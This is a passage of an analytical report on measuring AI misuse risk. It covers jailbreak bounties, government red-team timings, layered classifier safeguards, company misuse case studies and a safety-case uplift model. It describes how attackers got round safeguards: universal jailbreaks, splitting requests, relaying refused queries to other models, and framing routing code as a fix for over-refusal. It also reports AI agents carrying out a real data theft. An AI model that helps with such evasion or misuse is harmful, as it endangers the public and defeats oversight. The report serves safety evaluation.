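| Cheap first check, then a stronger classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 queries | 0 in the bounty, but other experts found some |
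| Production version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 queries, about 1,736 hours | 0 |
| Safeguards of Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5 | over 1,000 hours | 0 |

The production version's most impressive result may be its low refusal rate. In a trial run on real traffic in December 2025, it flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 44% for the prototype. Anthropic can now offer a product that resists attackers seeking a large bounty and is still usable.

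The evidence that the production version is harder to break than its predecessors is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues compare versions by their high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that get passing answers to more than five of the eight questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the version with separate classifiers and one in 198,000 queries to the production version. At the older version's rate, testers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The difference in universal jailbreaks is even less conclusive. Testers found four in the older version and none in the production version, but at the older version's rate, they would find none in 198,000 queries about a third of the time.

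These calculations simplify by treating every query as an equal and independent chance of success. Anthropic also changed the tests for the last two of the four versions, giving testers sample questions with their marking schemes, raising the top payment and replacing half of the target questions. If these changes made testers more effective, the raw figures understate the improvement.

#### What counts as universal

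The zeros in the table also depend on the definition of a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues define it as one that works on a majority of the questions in a domain, but their headline results count only attacks that work on all eight. Nine reports in the first bounty got passing answers to more than six questions out of ten, and the one high-risk vulnerability in the production version worked on more than five out of eight. Counting attacks that work on a majority of questions, and accepting half the detail as enough, would give a nonzero result for both systems.

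Soon after Claude Fable 5 went on sale, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A shared definition of a jailbreak would make such disputes easier to settle. Outsiders also need to know which questions the attack got the model to answer, how complete the answers were, and whether the model would have answered them without the attack.

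An attack that passes on every question may still produce poor answers. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading instead of defeating the safeguards, and that many of the answers were much less useful than one would expect from their scores. Cunningham and colleagues measured how much two attacks that resembled successful ones reduced a model's accuracy. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other, a relative loss (or "jailbreak tax") of 56% and 34%. Each question has four options, so the first attack left the model only a little better than guessing. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that a patient attacker could find a less damaging one, as Cunningham and colleagues warn.

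### How long government experts need

The British government's AISI has its own red team, which often works with developers before a release. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and reports that the second took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for biological misuse. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the team's work, gives the times as about ten minutes and over seven hours. AISI also states that the team has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

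The 40-fold figure compares two kinds of work, because the team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew and spent seven hours breaking the second. Both times are realistic, since attackers can use public attacks too. But if the seven-hour attack became public and the developer didn't block it, the next person might need only ten minutes. So the time to find a jailbreak is a fair measure of the barrier only while the jailbreak stays secret.

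Davies calls the time a jailbreak takes a "pretty rough metric", and his other figures show that it varies widely by model and type of harm. Jailbreaking the latest models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours. On one model, the team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes to find one for other kinds of harm. A company can therefore truthfully report strong biological safeguards while people post offensive output from the same model.

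Models don't seem to become much harder to jailbreak just by becoming more capable. In a competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, a model's score on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. Davies attributes the progress in resisting attacks to targeted spending by companies on classifiers and training. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable successor will be safer, and has to test it too.

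A handful of AISI experts broke every system they tested within hours, while hundreds of Anthropic's bounty hunters failed over thousands of hours. The main reason for the difference may be that hours spent by different people don't combine into one long attempt. The first bounty's 4,720 hours come to about 26 per active tester, and the demo's 3,700 to about 11 per participant. In the later version with separate classifiers, the universal jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours to develop. Many participants in the earlier tests probably stopped before even a talented person would have succeeded.

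Red-teaming results also depend on the testers' skill and tools. No one in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version on Claude Opus 4, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Someone who read only the bounty result would have overestimated that system's strength.

#### The figures from 2026

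For biology, Anthropic's bounties are the most recent public tests with stated hours, while AISI's published times date from 2025. AISI's best-known figure from 2026 comes from a hacking test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times before release, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, so the six-hour figure doesn't measure the safeguards on the released model.

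In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools spread, hours of expert labour will become a less useful measure, because an attacker can leave a program running overnight. Testers would also have to report the number of queries, the computing cost and the number of blocked requests, since a developer's monitoring could detect these.

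The strongest models also respond to suspicious requests in new ways. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a September 2026 Irish Times article on biological safeguards, Claude Fable 5 passes most questions about biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An attacker who fails to get past Fable's safeguards may still get an answer, but from a weaker model with its own safeguards. Testers therefore need to record whether a request got an answer and which model gave it.

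### Testing the layers apart

Testing the whole product shows whether an attack succeeds, but not which layer stopped it if it failed. Sharma and colleagues separated the layers by replaying a random sample of their testers' prompts against different versions of Claude. Without any safeguards, only about 16% of the prompts produced an answer that counted as a successful attack, because many testers had distorted their questions while disguising them. With trained refusals alone, the rate was about 14%. Adding a classifier on requests lowered it to 2%, and adding a second one on answers lowered it to 0.5%. Trained refusals therefore stopped only about an eighth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and the classifiers stopped nearly all the rest.

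SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra is a more recent example, from an outside organisation. OpenAI gave SecureBio several variants of the model before its release on 17 November 2026. One had no biological safeguards, one had trained refusals but no biological classifiers, and others had the full protection customers would get.

The most important finding came from the harder version of the DNA screening task. In every variant with full protection, the system around the model blocked all the requests. With the classifiers off, leaving only its trained refusals, the model refused just 2.1%. Earlier OpenAI models that SecureBio had tested in this condition, such as GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request.

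The 2.1% figure makes the model look somewhat worse than it was, because in some cases the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one before helping. SecureBio points out that the user could still apply the same approach to the dangerous sequence.

SecureBio got access on 26 October and reported its preliminary findings on 30 October. On 6 November it received updated variants, and the one without classifiers refused every request. The final report followed on 13 November, four days before the release.

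#### What the second layer adds

If the classifiers miss a share c of requests, and the model refuses a share r of those that reach it, then

share answered = c × (1 − r)

Suppose the classifiers miss 1% of requests. If the model itself refuses 2.1% of those (r = 2.1%), the product answers 0.98% of all requests. If r is 100%, it answers none. In a test of the finished product with a hundred requests, both versions could easily block every one. SecureBio found the difference because it could switch off the classifiers, which an ordinary customer can't do.

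The trained refusals matter most when c is high. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have trusted access programmes that give vetted users access to advanced capabilities. SecureBio notes that the classifiers may be disabled for these users, in which case c is 1 and the model's own refusals are the only technical barrier. Software errors can also disable a layer. During Anthropic's first bounty, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until the company found that a bug had let text through after a classifier flagged it.

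The formula is less reassuring about skilled attackers, because r is the model's refusal rate for requests that get past the classifiers. A jailbreak that fools a classifier by disguising a request may also fool the model, so r could be far below 100% for those requests. In Anthropic's replayed attacks, trained refusals added very little protection. OpenAI's newer training may resist such attacks better, but a perfect score on a fixed set of requests can't establish that.

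The result also covers only one task. SecureBio reported the failure to OpenAI, which fixed it within about a week, and SecureBio then checked the fix with the same benchmark. The new refusals might extend to every related request or mainly to requests that resemble the benchmark. New questions that OpenAI did not know about would help to show which, as would expert attempts to jailbreak the updated variant with its classifiers still off.

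Pre-release access was useful here because outsiders testing the released product would have seen it refuse everything, and the weak layer might have gone unnoticed until somebody got past the classifiers. It also gave OpenAI time to repair the model before release. But the arrangement relied on OpenAI's willingness to share the variants, act on the finding and let SecureBio publish it.

### What a failed attack leaves open

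A working attack may exist even after many others have failed. If people discover universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, 1,736 hours of testing without a discovery are compatible with a rate as high as one every 580 hours or so, at the usual 95% confidence level. A forum of 100 enthusiasts could put in 580 hours over a long weekend. The real rate might be far lower, but the test was too small to show it.

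It is hard to say whether testers do better or worse than real attackers. Anthropic's testers had several advantages. They knew how the system was built and learned which of their answers had passed, while a real attacker can often find out whether an answer is any good only by following it in a laboratory. In the demo, Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged all week and did not take the fast countermeasures it would use against real attackers, such as investigating people who keep triggering the classifiers. Its safeguards staff monitor real accounts for misuse, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025).

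Other differences favour the attacker. The first bounty paid $95,000 in total, about $20 per estimated hour of work, with no guaranteed reward. A state or a well-funded group can offer experts much more. Testers could also qualify for payment with answers half as detailed as an unsafeguarded model's, so they had little reason to perfect an attack that already met that threshold. They worked on preset questions in a chat window, whereas an attacker can choose the questions and may use an agent that carries out whole tasks.

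The published hours probably overestimate g for a novice working alone, because AISI's seven hours were specialists' work. But they may underestimate g for an expert team or for anyone who can copy an expert's jailbreak.

Outside testers often have very little time as well. SecureBio had access to the pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for one week, from 2 to 9 April 2026. With GPT-6.2 Astra, it had 18 days from first access to final report, and it had the updated variants for only the last seven. The one universal jailbreak against Anthropic's single-classifier system took its finder 100 hours. At eight hours a day, that is more than 12 days of work, which would not fit in a one-week test.

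Testers also withhold much of what they did from readers of the published results. They have good reasons to keep working attacks secret, but some of the missing information would be harmless to publish. AISI didn't name the two models in its 40-fold comparison, so readers can't use it to choose between products. Developers' reports on capability tests have similar gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked such reports against STREAM, a published reporting framework for chemical and biological tests. Even for its best-described evaluation, the report on Gemini 2.5 Pro fully or partly met only 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the report on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23.

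### Bounties that stay open and published standards

Developers can keep searching for jailbreaks after release. NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI made its biological bug bounty permanent and doubled the top reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. The programme had begun as a limited challenge for GPT-5.5 and continued with GPT-5.6. Unlike a short test, a permanent bounty gives people time for slow attacks and lets them try new techniques as they appear.

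A bounty also gives a rough estimate of what a jailbreak costs to find. If skilled people know about a $50,000 reward and nobody claims it for months, the time and effort needed to find a jailbreak are probably worth more than that, at least for those allowed to take part. But an unclaimed reward could equally mean that few people tried. OpenAI selects the participants and has them sign a non-disclosure agreement, so the public would have to rely on the company to publish the number of testers, their hours and their results, which it could do without revealing any attack.

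Developers can also check that old problems haven't come back. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes repeating earlier successful jailbreaks against the new model and running new rounds of automated attacks. Such regression tests can't detect an attack that nobody has found yet, but they take little effort, and the near-disappearance of trained refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra is a good reason to run them on each layer of safeguards separately.

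Testing standards make results easier to compare. SecureBio reviewed its GPT-6.2 Astra assessment against AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for transparent independent evaluations. In February 2025, AISI published its own principles for evaluating safeguards. Later that year, it explored with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre how far the software industry's system for reporting security flaws could work for jailbreaks. Such a system would give someone who finds a jailbreak a way to report it to the developer before making it public.

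AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* proposes that developers test each safeguard separately, combine the results into an estimate of how much the safeguards slow attackers, and keep updating that estimate with evidence from continuous testing or a bounty. The developer would then strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model whenever the estimated risk became too high. This is a better use of red-teaming than a single test before launch, provided the developer decides beforehand which result would make it act.

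## Evidence from real use

Red-teamers attack a model because a company or government asked them to, so researchers need records of real use to find out whether anyone else is trying to misuse it, and for what. These records mainly help estimate N, the number of serious attempts, and show who makes them. AI companies hold most of the records and publish a small, hand-picked part.

### From a flag to a published case

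A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it. Classifiers flag suspicious requests and answers as they happen, and slower checks can look for patterns across many conversations. The company also knows an account's history, including its email address and network, and which other accounts share them. A risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 lists real-time classifiers and offline monitoring alongside access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response. Google DeepMind has a team, under Dawn Bloxwich, that investigates suspicious activity across its models, according to The Irish Times.

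Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) describes an investigation that began with one flag. In May 2026, a biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project involved gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, on the chikungunya virus's ability to spread and evade the immune system. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. That combination worried Anthropic enough to investigate further, even though the classifier had apparently blocked every related exchange.

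The investigators found that the request came from a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform hid its users' locations and sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days and got Claude to write much of the code that steered biology questions to more permissive models by describing the job as a fix for excessive refusals.

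Other cases begin with outside information. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-written social media posts and led to a supposed expert institute in Israel, whose website contained copied and misattributed academic work.

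Misuse becomes a published case only if it triggers an alert, someone picks that alert out from the others, the investigation finds enough evidence, and the company decides to publish. Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse.

### Why most alarms are false

Picking out the right alarm is hard because real misuse is so rare. In an invented example, people have 100 million conversations with a model, and 100 of these are real attempts at serious misuse. A detector catches 95% of the real attempts and wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in 1,000. It raises 95 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so

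share of alarms that are real = 95 ÷ (95 + 100,000) ≈ 0.1%

Reviewing every alarm at ten minutes each would take eight or nine people a full year. The hypothetical detector's alarm rate is not unusually high. Anthropic's production classifier flagged 0.05% of real queries, a rate that would produce 50,000 flags in 100 million queries.

A second check can help a lot. If it keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, reviewers have about 1,100 alarms left, of which roughly 8% are real. But the two checks together miss about 15 of the 100 attempts.

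Companies can also count the flagged conversations on each account, since someone with a serious harmful project will have many conversations. This count can mislead because false alarms aren't random. If they were, an innocent person with 30 conversations would almost never have three. But a vaccine researcher who works on a dangerous virus may set off the same classifier every day, and would then look just like an attacker.

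The number of flags is therefore a very poor measure of N. If real attempts in the example doubled from 100 to 200, total flags would rise by only about 0.1%. If the detector's false alarm rate rose from 1 to 1.1 per 1,000 harmless conversations, it would add 10,000 flags. A reported 10% rise in flags could therefore reflect a surge in real attempts or a routine software update.

### Anthropic's biological cases

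Anthropic's September report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities). Apart from one distillation case, all of the misuse involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more powerful Fable and Mythos.

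In the cyber cases, Anthropic defines uplift as the harm people cause with AI beyond what they would cause without it. It judges this by speed, scale and depth, which are roughly how fast attackers work, how many targets they reach and how far they get with each. Unlike in a trial, nobody does the same task without the model, so investigators have to imagine the comparison. They can often tell that work went quickly, but they can only make an informed guess about how long the same person would have needed without AI.

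The report describes four biological cases besides the chikungunya project. The one with the most alarming subject involved a researcher outside the US who studied how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. These viruses kill about half of the people with confirmed infections but don't yet spread efficiently from person to person. The researcher planned to introduce genetic changes associated with adaptation to mammals and airborne spread, and the researcher's group probably had physical samples of the virus.

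Over several weeks, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about planning studies, analysing data, interpreting experiments and writing up the work. The researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models, because classifiers on the stronger models block such research. Anthropic judged that Claude provided limited uplift, much less than a more capable model would have. It describes Claude's help as mainly clerical assistance in analysing data and in coming up with and designing studies.

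That judgement is plausible, since a trained virologist with a laboratory can do most of this without a chatbot. But designing studies is skilled work, and Anthropic gives no measurement of how useful the advice was. The case is better evidence about the safeguards. For this user, g was apparently close to zero on the strong models and close to 1 on the weak ones, so an assessor has to calculate the risk separately for each model a company sells. But the case doesn't establish that the classifiers stop researchers of this kind in general, because the report would not include anyone who got help from a strong model without being flagged.

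In the third case, a user drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus, in about an hour with Claude Opus 5. The user reached Claude through a reseller with more than a dozen customers. The project aimed to find genes that help the virus evade the immune system and to confirm that deleting one of them weakens the virus. The classifiers did not block the work because its stated aim was a weaker virus. Claude made writing the proposal much faster, but the laboratory work would take as long as before.

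The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins. One researcher used Claude to build a collection of venom molecules and a system for improving them, with the stated goal of finding painkillers and other drugs. Some of the molecules act on targets involved in paralysis. Another researcher redesigned toxins by computer for a national research programme and told Claude to keep descriptions of the toxins and viral proteins vague in progress reports. The classifiers hardly interfered with either project, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons, and these were trained researchers working on new molecules that could become medicines.

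### Why nobody could settle the intent

None of these users said they wanted a weapon. Anthropic calls them working scientists and does not claim they intended harm. In the New York Times report *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, on the chikungunya project: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised."

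The text of a conversation can't show whether a scientist's work is meant to cause harm, because the same experiments can serve a vaccine programme or a weapons programme. Even the scientist may not know. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A skilled attacker also has good reason to make requests look ordinary, so an openly stated wish to do harm is often a sign of an amateur.

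The users' secrecy seems more telling, but much of it has an innocent explanation. Anthropic bars whole countries from its service, so any scientist there who wants to use Claude has to hide their location, whatever they are working on. Hiding it therefore doesn't help distinguish the dangerous users from the rest. The vague progress reports are harder to explain this way, although a scientist may also want to protect unpublished results. Anthropic banned both toxin researchers' accounts for breaking its rules on supported regions, which it could establish without determining what the research was for.

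According to Volz, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the report before its release, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Anthropic's conclusion is narrower. It sees no evidence that Claude is making biological attacks imminent, but it does see state-linked groups doing significant dual-use research and routinely getting around its access controls. An assessor who counted the five cases as five attempts to build a weapon would be adopting Weber's reading, which the published facts don't establish.

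### A cyber case in which the model did the work

Intent is much easier to judge in cases of clear theft. One of Anthropic's cyber cases concerns suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. AI agents did nearly all of the work for one affiliate, which broke into a software provider and from there took data belonging to roughly 200 of the provider's customers. The affiliate then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours.

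The investigators could see the model's commands and how the victims' systems responded, so they could tell whether its help was useful. The case also answers one doubt about RAND's test of hacking agents, because the victims were real organisations, whereas RAND used practice systems without defenders. It can't show how often such attacks fail, since a report on notable cases is unlikely to include a thief who gave up quickly.

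It is less clear how much of the harm was caused by AI. Groups like this stole data on a large scale before they had AI agents, and people still chose the targets and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic points out that in several of the most serious breaches, a person directed every step. Heavy automation therefore suggests that attacks have become easier to carry out, which could raise N, but it doesn't by itself raise H.

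In one conventional weapons case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic found no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. Investigators rarely have this kind of evidence about outcomes, and without it they can only say what help a person received.

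### What other companies report

Misusers may exaggerate their success, as a case from OpenAI's recent reports on influence operations suggests. In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they worked for. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the operators used ChatGPT to write internal reports on their successes, and that OpenAI could not corroborate all of those successes. The operators also asked the model to find incidents they could claim credit for without having been involved.

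A company reading its logs can be misled because users sometimes lie to their superiors. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* describes an Iranian operation that pitched articles under invented journalists' names. Its internal reports appeared to use misleading calculations to inflate its effect. OpenAI still put the Russian campaign in the second-highest category on a scale of impact because politicians in several countries had probably commented publicly as a result. That is the highest rating it has given any operation it disrupted. Two months earlier, it had found only small audiences for the supposed Israeli institute.

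Anthropic also found that most influence operations drew little genuine attention. One reason may be that AI companies can catch an operation while its operators are still writing the material. If so, detection partly explains the low average impact of detected operations, and that average is weak evidence about operations that nobody interrupts.

Each company also sees only its own part of a project. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that people may use different models at different stages. A fake dating business that Anthropic investigated used Claude for the conversations, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model for pictures. If three companies each judge their own contribution to be small, nobody may notice how much the whole project depended on AI. Companies can partly remedy this by sharing their findings, as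 they did in this case.

The dating case also shows that company data work well for common harms that take place inside the chat, because the provider can measure their extent directly. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas, about 2.36 million messages and at least 25,000 people who had talked to the personas. A provider can't directly measure the harm from a biological weapon, because somebody would have to build and release it elsewhere.

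### Evidence from people who used the models

Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian insurgency, for a study published in July 2026. The interviews took place over 57 sessions in 2025 and 2026 and included members of both of the group's factions. According to Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*, they reported using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks, fix weapons, design explosive devices and improve their surveillance.

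Former commanders said foreign fighters from Islamic State introduced the tools from about 2023. The trainers brought laptops, paid subscriptions and software to hide users' locations, and they taught ways to get past refusals. Both factions set up units to manage access and train others. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that Juelich told the news agency AFP the groups had "really institutionalised" AI.

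If these accounts are accurate, a threat model that assumes a novice works alone with a chatbot misses the help the novice can get from other people. A fighter with no technical skill may have a colleague who can phrase the questions and a trainer who knows how to get the model to answer them. An organisation needs to learn a jailbreak only once, so average g across its members could be much higher than a test of unaided novices suggests.

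The evidence has serious limits. Premium Times reviewed the 93-page study and notes that it includes no platform records or forensic evidence, and that Juelich could not corroborate several of the claims. People who have left an armed group may exaggerate, misremember or tell an interviewer what they think she wants to hear. The study also reports that members believed AI made them more effective, but did not measure any improvement. Participants in Active Site's laboratory trial lost confidence in the models over the weeks, so first impressions of a chatbot's usefulness can be wrong.

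Still, interviews and company logs each lack information that the other can provide. A former fighter may not know which model version he used, but he can describe what his unit did with the answer, which no provider can see. The study is also hard to reconcile with the view, described in HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, that jihadist groups adopt AI slowly and mostly for propaganda. The uses described in the published accounts are conventional, and none involves biological weapons. This fits the expectation in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think-tank CSIS, that the effects of AI on terrorism will be cumulative rather than revolutionary.

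Investigations after an attack can add a few more cases. The German broadcaster DW reports that a 16-year-old in Finland wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates in May 2025. This case belongs in a count of attackers who used AI, but it is almost no evidence of uplift, because help with a manifesto doesn't make someone more capable of carrying out a stabbing.

### Counts without denominators

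Records like these are good evidence that a kind of misuse exists, since one well-documented case is enough to prove it. They also show what methods people use and how they adapt when a company blocks them. For example, Claude refused an Iranian user's openly malicious requests nine times out of ten, but the user had more success after splitting the work into small, harmless-looking pieces.

Such records can't provide a rate. According to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, OpenAI acts every week against between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts involved in campaigns to copy its models. The number of people involved may be much smaller, because one operator can open thousands of accounts. Sometimes one account serves several people, as when a dozen customers of a reseller share it or a Boko Haram unit manages access for other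 fighters. To turn a number of accounts into N, an assessor would need to know how many people are behind them and how many others the company missed.

Percentages of detected cases have a similar problem. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's article, summarises Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to write malware. This figure describes only the accounts Anthropic caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 attackers ask for malware and another 1,000 ask only for help researching their targets. If the company catches and bans 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, 75% of the banned accounts will have asked for malware, although only half of the attackers did.

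Anthropic came closest to measuring a rate for biology when it searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. This is more informative than five selected stories because it covers a fixed period and a defined group. But Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts it searched or how many of the 35 efforts were worrying, and the search covered only activity it could already connect to those institutions.

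#### Estimating what the company missed

A company could estimate the number of undetected cases with a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Here, the two catches would be the cases found by classifiers and the cases found through outside tips:

estimated total = (found by classifiers × found through tips) ÷ found by both

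If classifiers found 40 cases, tips pointed to 10, and 4 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 100 cases. The company would have found 46 of them and missed 54. The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more or less likely to be on the other. Careful attackers probably avoid both classifiers and informants, so the true total could be much higher. Even so, a rough estimate would be more useful than a count of bans alone, and none of the reports described here includes such an estimate.

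### Users nobody can watch

Even a model's provider cannot see some conversations, because businesses with confidential data can arrange for zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep their conversations. The platform in the chikungunya case used a service with this arrangement, and its customers continued to reach Claude that way after the bans. Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology will require keeping some data and verifying who the users are.

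That would make misuse easier to investigate, but it would mostly burden people who have done nothing wrong. In the invented example, the detector flags about 1,000 innocent conversations for every real attempt it catches. A drug company may reasonably not want a provider's staff reading its unpublished research. Limiting retention and identity checks to the most dangerous capabilities would affect fewer people, but the provider would have less information about everything else.

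Nobody monitors an open-weight model that a person runs on their own computer. Several users in Anthropic's cases had already moved part of their work to tools the company could not monitor. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards, but the finished system runs on local models, so banning the account did not shut it down. A defence researcher in China ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude. The Yemeni group had built a simulation toolkit that works offline.

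This makes trends hard to interpret. If a company tightens its monitoring and then detects fewer cases, it may have deterred misuse, or the more capable misusers may have switched to other models. If they switched, the cases it still detects would come increasingly from people who are careless or who badly need the strongest models.

### Can outsiders believe the companies?

In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs (2026) quotes a critic on X who responded to Anthropic's report by complaining that the company says things that "cannot be verified" and that the media repeat them unquestioningly. Combs also notes a related accusation, that AI companies spread panic to show how powerful their models are. The complaint about verification is reasonable, because only Anthropic has the logs and it chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic also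 has an interest in some of its conclusions. In the report, it argues for trusted access programmes like the ones it offers and accuses several competitors of copying its models.

However, outsiders can check some of the claims. For many of the cyber cases, Anthropic published technical traces such as web domains and network addresses, which security firms can compare with their own data. Microsoft had described the method behind one of the espionage operations in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report. In the Central African case, the investigators who supplied the tip also confirmed who was involved. Publishing an invented case would be risky when victims, governments and rival companies hold parts of the same evidence.

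The biological cases don't have this protection, because Anthropic withheld the countries, institutions and most technical details, so no outside scientist can identify the work and judge how dangerous it was. Anthropic had a good reason, since naming people it doesn't accuse of intending harm could put them in danger. Weber and the microbiologist Susan Monarez read the report before publication, but that is not the same as examining the conversations. It is reasonable to believe that the conversations took place, but to treat Anthropic's description of their danger, and of its own limited contribution, as an interested party's judgement.

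A few vetted outsiders could resolve much of this by reading a random sample of the flagged conversations under a confidentiality agreement. They could then publish how often they agreed with the company, without naming anyone. The sample should be random because an auditor who saw only the five cases the company chose could confirm that they were real but not learn what it had left out.

### What few known cases can and can't show

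No one has publicly documented a mass-casualty biological attack carried out with AI's help. For such rare events, a short period without one is weak evidence that the risk is small. The following table uses invented attack rates, an invented toll of 100,000 deaths per attack, and a model in which attacks happen at random at a constant rate.

| True rate of attacks | Expected deaths per year | Chance of no attack in three years |
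|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 years | 100 | 99.7% |
| One in 100 years | 1,000 | 97% |
| One in 10 years | 10,000 | 74% |
| One a year | 100,000 | 5% |

Three years without an attack make it very unlikely that such attacks happen every year. They give little help in choosing between the first two rows, because three years without an attack are almost certain in both, even though the expected harm differs tenfold. The rate is also unlikely to be constant. An assessor can learn little about the risk from strong models from years when models were weak, and an attack that somebody began planning last month is not yet in any record.

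The scarcity of known attempts gives sceptics a better argument. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, one successful attack per century means about one attempt a year, so three years should produce about three. If companies and police discover half of all attempts, there would be about a 22% chance that they had discovered none in that time, compared with 86% if attacks were ten times rarer. Finding no attempts would therefore be fairly good evidence for the lower rate.

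If they discover only one attempt in 20, the two chances are 86% and 98.5%, and the silence is very weak evidence. Nobody outside the companies knows which of these detection rates is more accurate, and it isn't clear whether the bird flu and chikungunya projects should count as attempts.

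## Putting the evidence into a risk model

Company records are little help in estimating N, while trials and red-teaming give only rough estimates of the chance of success. A developer still has to decide whether to release a model. It can make that decision easier to inspect by putting all the estimates into one calculation and seeing which matter most.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, do this for an imaginary developer. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is below a stated level. Theirs covers novices who work alone with less than $30,000, and they count a project as an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. In the earlier formula with g, an attacker gets either the model's full help or none. Clymer and colleagues instead model safeguards as delays,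 so an attacker may eventually get every answer but too slowly to finish the project.

### From red-team hours to lost time

Experts on the threat write a set of requests that covers what a novice would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get answers from the safeguarded assistant, in any order and with any wording. Each answer gets a grade from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unsafeguarded variant's answer). For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent. It then combines these curves into one that predicts how long it would take to fulfill any number of requests.

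Account bans need a separate test, because testers who kept losing their accounts would produce little data. In the main test, testers keep their accounts but learn when they would have lost them, and the developer adds a time penalty. A second team estimates the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that the team can't try.

For a tester who finds a universal jailbreak, the curve stays flat for hours and then rises steeply, which an attack success rate can't show.

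### The uplift model

The developer then calculates how much harm the assistant adds in a year:

U = R(post) − R(none)

R(x) = a · D · ∫ pₓ(t) f_T(t) dt

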